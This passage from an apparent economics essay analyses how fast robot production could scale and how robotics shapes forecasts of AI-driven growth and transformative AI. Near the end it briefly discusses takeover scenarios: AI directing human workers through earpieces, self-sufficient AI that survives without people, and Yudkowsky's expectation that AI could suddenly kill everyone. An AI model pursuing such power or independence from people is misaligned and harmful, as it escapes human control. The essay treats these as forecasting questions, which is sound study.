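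Experts disagree widely about how quickly robots will improve. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, according to *Humanoid robots are coming*, a briefing from *The Economist* reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) predicts that robots will take many years, or even decades, to match human workers. Today's most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours.

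The benchmarks support Gajewski on how fast the software is improving, but they are much less useful for judging whether a robot can work for a year without breaking down. The robot maker Reflex wants its robots' wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about a year and a half. If robots wore out that quickly, they would depreciate far faster than the 10 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's growth estimate.

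### Driverless taxis

Taxi driving is a physical job that AI already does at scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving 500,000 rides a week by May 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026), up from about 400,000 in February. The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or about 250,000 a week, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

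These numbers are growing fast but are still small compared with the whole economy. If a taxi driver gives two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, Waymo's cars do the work of about 6,000 drivers.

Waymo's driverless cars appear to be safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, which found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Waymo's cars drove mostly on city streets, often slow ones, so they faced different conditions from the human drivers.

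Unusual situations remain a problem for driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into a construction zone and another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It had already done so in May, partly because of construction zones, and had resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). City-street rides have continued.

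Construction zones, like unfamiliar kitchens, are hard because the layout is new every time. The ban also shows a risk in replacing many workers with copies of the same software. A single software flaw can take a whole fleet off the freeway, whereas other taxi drivers can keep working when one makes a mistake.

Even a safe robot that works at scale may lose money for years. Alphabet's division that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on sales of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The loss doesn't measure what a ride costs, because the division includes other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion.

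### How many robots do factories make?

In their second Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production has been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
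| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière call this projection highly speculative. Doubling production is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers don't yet want humanoids for useful work. The research firm Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. Demand for these uses could run out long before production reached millions a year.

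The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security. Unlike humanoids, robotic arms are useful and widely used, but their production has grown slowly because the market is mature.

### How fast could production grow?

Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to see how fast factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The middle columns show how many times larger output became each year, before and after the surge began.

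| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

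Denain and Rivière consider a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times most relevant to robots. Production of quadruped robots, for example, now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.2 to 5.1, so production would double about every five to seven months. For mature products such as robot arms and drones, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but no government is likely to order them to build robots. However, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be far more profitable than tanks. The comparisons show that such growth is possible, but not what would limit it.

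The first limit on robot production is factory space. With an unlimited budget, a company can build and equip a new robot factory in China in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant could cut that to 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

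Finding workers for those factories looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 people, so each worker would make at least 83 robots a year. Even a robot only a tenth as good as a person at this work could help make about eight more a year. That seems to meet Mookherjee and Ray's condition for robots to multiply without people, but only for the final stage of production, because the estimate leaves out everyone who makes the motors, steel and machine tools. It is also optimistic compared with Agility's RoboFab, an existing humanoid factory that plans to make 10,000 robots a year with 500 staff, or 20 per worker.

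The component that most limits production is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million a year of one essential type, and Denain and Rivière's humanoid design uses six, so current supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number built in 2025. The supply of a second type sets the same limit. Reaching it would require humanoid makers to buy every reducer of both types, leaving none for other machines.

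More dexterous hands would reduce the number of humanoids that could be built with the current supply of reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (devices that move a joint) in each hand, and if other companies followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, current supply could support only about 170,000 humanoids a year.

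But manufacturers can expand reducer production much more easily than chip production. Reducers don't need clean rooms, and their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

They combine these limits in a scenario where robots become highly useful at the end of 2027. By then, factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming smooth exponential growth.

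| Denain and Rivière's judgement | Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Doubling time of production | Total made from 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million | 9–12 months | 2–3 million |
| Plausible | 5–10 million | 6–8 months | 4.5–7.5 million |
| Only if things go unusually well | Over 15 million | Under 6 months | Over 10 million |

Davidson and Hadshar's proposed robot doubling time of about a year looks realistic for humanoids in their first few years, but not necessarily for the mines and power plants that supply them.

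The total would still be small compared with the human workforce. Even at Binder's figure of four full-time employees per robot, 7.5 million humanoids would do the work of 30 million people, while billions do physical work today. At the speed of current robots, they would do the work of perhaps a quarter as many. Other robots would add to this, especially arms and wheeled machines, which often suit industrial work better than humanoids.

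Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, and they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Both assumptions could make their estimates too low. They expect robots to speed up production only after factories have made the first few large batches, so until 2030 the greater uncertainty may be how much AI could improve factory design and management.

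The scenario also depends on robots becoming useful by the end of 2027, which is far from certain. Experts cited by *The Economist* expect the first million humanoids to take 5 to 15 years to reach American homes. *The Economist* suggests that robots will spread to homes first because household chores need little strength, which makes the machines safer, and because few people would object to robots taking over chores such as loading the dishwasher.

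### Are robots cheaper than workers?

Robot hardware has become much cheaper. A humanoid cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and a Chinese equivalent now costs about $50,000, according to Hindustan Times. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). This may be partly due to a shift towards smaller models, such as the $13,500 Unitree G1. Some humanoids are more expensive, and Rivière and Denain put Figure's at $130,000.

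Whether a robot is worth buying depends on the wages it saves. Suppose a $23,000 robot works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, doing the work a person would do in five hours. If it replaces workers who earn $30 an hour, it saves $150 a day and pays for itself in five months. If they earn $3 an hour, the robot takes over four years to pay for itself, and it might wear out first.

This leaves out the cost of repairs, electricity and AI. The cheapest model in Leet and colleagues' test cost $5.50 an hour, which would come to $110 a day. At that price, the payback time would rise to about 19 months in the high-wage case, and the robot would never pay for itself in the low-wage case. But AI costs are falling quickly, so this might not be true for long.

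An opinion column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan argues that cheap manual labour weakens the incentive to automate. Investors have limited capital, and they may earn more by making programmers more productive than by building robots to clean floors. The incentive could weaken further if displaced office workers push manual wages down, as they eventually do in Kording and Marinescu's baseline model.

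The best evidence that wages affect automation comes from *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a study led by Erik Brynjolfsson. It compares similar US manufacturing firms on opposite sides of state borders, where minimum wages differ, using data from 1992 to 2021. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average, for example from 5 percent of plants to 5.4 percent. Fortune (2026) describes studies from Turkey, China and Germany that also linked higher minimum wages to more robots, especially where workers did routine manual tasks.

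If the effect works equally in reverse, a 10 percent fall in manual wages would reduce adoption by about 8 percent. That seems small next to a 72 percent fall in robot prices over two years. But the US data mostly come from a period when robots did fixed, repetitive jobs in factories. Firms might respond more strongly to wages once robots can do a much wider range of work, because they could choose between a person and a machine for more jobs.

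Governments can also affect whether robots are cheaper than workers. China gives its robot makers investment and training data, which the Al Bayan column describes as a deliberate way to attract private money. Cheap labour can also help robots spread, since some companies pay people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots that can't yet operate on their own. If robot prices keep falling, low wages will probably delay robots in the poorest countries and the worst-paid jobs without stopping them elsewhere.

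## How does leaving robotics out change projected growth and the date of transformative AI?

A model without robots can project too much growth or too little, depending on whether compute or people do the physical work in it. If people do it, the model leaves out the growth that robots could bring later. If compute does it, the model projects fast growth before anyone has built the machines to do the work. A model of AI research alone, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), may give the right date for AGI, but it can't date the economic change because it doesn't include output.

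| Who does the physical work in the model | Growth soon after AGI | Growth later | Date of fast economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About right | Too low | Too late, or never |
| Compute | Too high | About right | Too early |
| Nobody, as the model covers only AI research | No figure | No figure | No date |

The first two errors appear at different times. Suppose that AGI arrives in year 0 and output doubles over the next ten years while people still do the physical work. Robots then become plentiful, and output grows at 18 percent a year, Korinek and Suh's rate for a fully automated economy. One forecaster assumes that people will always do the physical work, so she predicts the doubling correctly but expects 2 percent annual growth after it. Another assumes that compute can do all the work and expects 18 percent growth from the start. The table shows output as a multiple of its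 level in year 0.

| Years after AGI | What happens: robots after ten years | Forecast if people always do physical work | Forecast if compute does it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.4 | 37 |
| 30 | 73 | 3 | 220 |

The forecast that leaves out robots is right for ten years, but it is too low by a factor of 5 after 20 years and 25 after 30. The other forecast stays three times too high from year 10 onwards, because it is in effect the right growth path about six years too early. Its error would have almost disappeared if robots had taken only four years to arrive and output had still doubled in that time, since output also doubles in about four years at 18 percent growth.

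### The Full Takeoff Model's dates

Davidson's 2023 simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. This AI arrived before 2030 in one in ten simulations, and in 2100 or later in at least one in ten. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median of 2045. The date depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train AGI. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of that compute from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date moved earlier, to 2033.

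The model's output figures are more relevant to robots than its dates. The last column converts Davidson's doubling times into annual growth.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

Growth is therefore explosive two years before AI can do all cognitive work. In a footnote to his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson says these rates are probably too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

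Physical work is another reason to doubt these projections. If the mix of goods stays the same, growth of 170 percent requires 170 percent more physical work. If two billion people do physical work today, the economy would need the equivalent of another 3.4 billion within a year. Even if each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, factories would have to make 850 million robots that year. They made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. People could switch to buying things that take less physical work, and AI could make workers more productive, but neither seems likely to close a gap that large within a year.

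After AGI, the model's projected growth is too slow. Its stock of physical capital takes many decades to start doubling every year, because no robots help to build it. Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy suggest that the stock could double every two or three years, even with people consuming part of the output. Adding robots would therefore make the model more realistic in both periods, with slower growth just before AGI and much faster growth a decade or so later.

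The date of AGI itself would probably change little. In the model, an extra percentage point of GDP growth adds a percentage point to the growth of spending on training runs. Five years before full cognitive automation, this adds only about 5 percentage points to the annual growth of effective compute, which is already nearly 80 percent. The effect is larger in the last two years, but by then little time is left for it to change the date.

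Davidson expects AI's impact to lag behind its capabilities, except that superhuman AI might remove the obstacles to its own deployment, in which case much of the impact could come quite suddenly. A sudden impact is plausible for software, and superhuman AI might also win over customers and regulators, but it would still have to build factories before it could build robots.

### How long would physical work stay with people?

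*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model of an economy based on compute, so that automating physical work takes much more compute than automating cognitive work. The change is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking and grasping, often take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics.

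In the numerical example, cognitive and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. People supply a billion hours of work a year. The economy starts with 10^22 operations a year, and this number grows by about 22 percent annually.

Replacing a billion hours of cognitive work takes 10^23 operations a year. This is ten times the starting level, and the economy reaches it after 11.5 years. Replacing physical work takes 10^30 operations a year, which the economy reaches after 92 years. In the 80 years in between, people do the physical work and receive half of all income. If AI can never do some essential physical task, people keep receiving that half permanently.

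The gap is 80 years because physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22 percent a year. It would shrink to 23 years if compute doubled every year, and to 12 if compute quadrupled.

The factor of 10 million is also at the top of the range that Bara's evidence allows. Bara cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second for a language model's reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for controlling a robot, so physical work could take anywhere from 100 to 10 million times as much compute. The table shows how long people would keep doing physical work after AI had taken over cognitive work.

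| Compute for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Compute grows 22% a year | Compute doubles every year | Compute quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 30,000 times | 52 years | 15 years | 7 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 23 years | 12 years |

Davidson's projected growth in chip spending and operations per dollar, without help from AI, falls between the first two columns. At that rate, compute would double every year and a half, and the longest gap would last 35 years. Davidson also counts better software as extra compute, which shortens the longest gap to 21 years.

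The figures of 11.5 and 92 years are much less reliable than the gap between them. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could perform 10^22 operations per second in 2025, but the example starts with 10^22 operations per year, about 30 million times less. With the larger number, the economy would have had enough compute for all the cognitive work in the example from the start, and enough for the physical work within six years. A billion hours is also the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees, far fewer than any large economy has.

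Bara also treats physical work as a single task that AI takes over all at once, although robots already fold towels for paying customers but can't yet assemble furniture. The gap measures only computation, so if robots take longer to build than the chips that control them, people will keep doing physical work for longer than the table suggests.

Faster growth in compute would also speed up the economy during the gap. With equal weights and σ at 1, output grows at half the continuous growth rate of compute. That is about 10 percent a year in Bara's example, 41 percent if compute doubles every year, and 100 percent if it quadruples. Growth could then be explosive before there were any robots. But this depends on σ being 1. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited compute could at most double output until machines took over the physical work.

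### From AGI to a billion robots

A billion robots would be enough to transform physical work. At Binder's figure of four workers per robot, they would do the work of four billion people. If they worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, they would replace slightly under a billion workers.

Suppose factories make 10 million robots in the first year and production doubles annually. They will have made 630 million after six years and 1.27 billion after seven. Ten million a year is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible for humanoids three years after demand surges. Going from the first highly useful robots to a billion would therefore take about nine or ten years. If AGI could control robots well from its first day, this would also be the time from AGI to a billion robots. If AGI could only do office work at first, the years it needed to learn to control robots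 would add to that time.

Converting car factories might let robot production start at a much larger scale. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, bases his estimate on the weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If car makers could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum post with the same estimates, suggests that converted car factories might reach a billion robots a year in under five years.

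But a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car, because much more of it is joints, motors and gearboxes. Using floor space instead, Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure, and end car production. Precision gearbox makers would also have to expand enormously to supply these factories.

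The next table shows how long it takes to make a billion robots from different starting points, assuming that production grows smoothly. These times don't include the years needed to reach each starting point.

| Production at the start | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million a year | 4.7 years | 8.4 years | 15 years |
| 10 million a year | 3.6 years | 6.1 years | 10 years |
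| 80 million a year (all car factories) | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |

The growth rate of robot production matters more than its starting level. Production that starts at 2 million robots a year and doubles annually would reach a total of one billion sooner than production that starts at 10 million and doubles every two years. At a steady 80 million a year, reaching one billion would take over 12 years.

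Forecasters disagree widely about how fast humanoid production could grow. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, made a "wild guess" of about tenfold growth a year if everyone treated humanoids as the key to winning a war. At that rate, production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to more than a billion a year within five years. At 2.8-fold growth a year, the rate Denain and Rivière found for American fighter planes in the Second World War, it would take about 11 years. Lee said in a debate that it would probably take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. The slower half of the table is consistent with that range.

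Wear delays the date less when robot production grows faster. If robots last 18 months and production doubles every year, about two-thirds of robots ever made are still working, because most of them are new. Reaching a billion working robots then takes about seven months longer than it would if robots never wore out. If production doubles every two years, it takes over two and a half years longer.

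### When would AI count as transformative?

These delays matter for some definitions of transformative AI but not others. A definition based on capability requires only that AI can do all cognitive work. One based on output might require world output to grow by more than 30 percent a year. One based on physical power could use what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand its own chips, power plants and mines if every human died.

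The table gives illustrative dates if AGI arrives in 2030, assuming robot production reaches 10 million a year three years after robots become useful and then doubles annually.

| Definition | If robots are useful in 2030 | If robots are useful in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all cognitive work | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI could sustain itself without people | 2035 | 2040 |
| World output grows by over 30 percent a year | 2037 | 2042 |

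The second row assumes that 50 million robots would be enough, based on Lee's guess that a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people for its physical work. The third row draws on Binder, who expects total production to take several years to double. He estimates that electricity generation, one of the slower sectors, would double in about four years and again in another two. If total output grew at the same pace, growth would pass 30 percent at around the time of the first doubling. The table counts these years from 2033, when factories are already making 10 million robots a year. That may be too late, because Binder's build-out begins with very few robots. Counting from when robots first become useful would bring the two dates forward to 2034 and 2039. If remote work were a good substitute for physical work, though, output could grow explosively from 2030 without any robots.

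The last two rows could easily come in the opposite order. A self-sufficient AI needs relatively few robots, but they have to do every job in the supply chain, including Lee's examples of climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. Lee thinks many tasks will need a person nearby for the 1 percent a robot can't do. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent. Fast growth needs many more robots, but people can fill in wherever the robots fail. If the last few tasks are very hard to automate, output could grow explosively for decades before AI could survive on its own.

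AI might also gain physical power by using people. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't accept it. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough if robots did most of the work, but Lee thought it would take far more.

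*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects no economic warning, with growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Cotra considers another route that doesn't depend on robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. A growth model would not capture either possibility, even if it included robots.

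Binder argues that a few years of delay in adopting AI is "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the calendar year of an industrial explosion, but less helpful to a government that wants to know how long it will have to prepare after AGI arrives. In the example above, it would have seven or twelve years, depending entirely on the robots. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that someone can expect the technology soon and still expect it to spread slowly. Some economic sceptics don't expect a transformed economy until the 2040s or later.

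### Do growth forecasts assume robots?

The best recent survey suggests that economists have reasons other than thinking of chatbots for forecasting modest growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters ("superforecasters") and members of the public to predict US growth. They then asked for a second prediction, assuming that AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

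That scenario includes robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the survey, describes robots that can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and as cheaply and reliably as human workers do today. But the scenario covers only what AI can do, so each forecaster had to judge how widely firms would use it. The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

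| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2025–2029 are weak evidence about the effect of robots, since capable robots might arrive only at the end of that period. More surprisingly, economists still expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2045–2049, compared with 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. By then, robots that could do almost any job would have existed for at least 15 years, long enough to build a billion of them at the rates above.

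Their written reasons included the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. These delays could explain slow growth in the early 2030s but hardly in the late 2040s. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That record is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it comes entirely from economies that could not manufacture their own workers.

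The economists seem to expect robots to replace people. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that skilled trades and industrial jobs will fall from 13 percent of the labour force to 8 percent by 2050, compared with 11 percent in their main forecast. Office jobs stay at about a fifth, while care and service jobs grow to 57 percent. The economists may therefore expect spending to shift towards human services, which would hold down GDP growth.

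On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The survey closed in February 2026, before language models recently got better at controlling robots, so the economists might give a higher number now. The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds and ended up with 69 economists, who were younger and less often cited than those invited.

Other low forecasts do leave robots out. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI could add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The estimate is based on the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software, so it is of little use for predicting growth in an economy with capable robots.

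At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Even at the top of Denain and Rivière's production scenario, there would be far too few humanoids by then to produce that growth. It would have to come mostly from AI doing remote work and helping people do physical work better.

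Karger and colleagues also found that forecasters' disagreements about how highly capable AI would affect the economy mattered more for their long-run forecasts than disagreements about how fast AI will improve. Individual forecasters were also unsure about these economic effects. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent.
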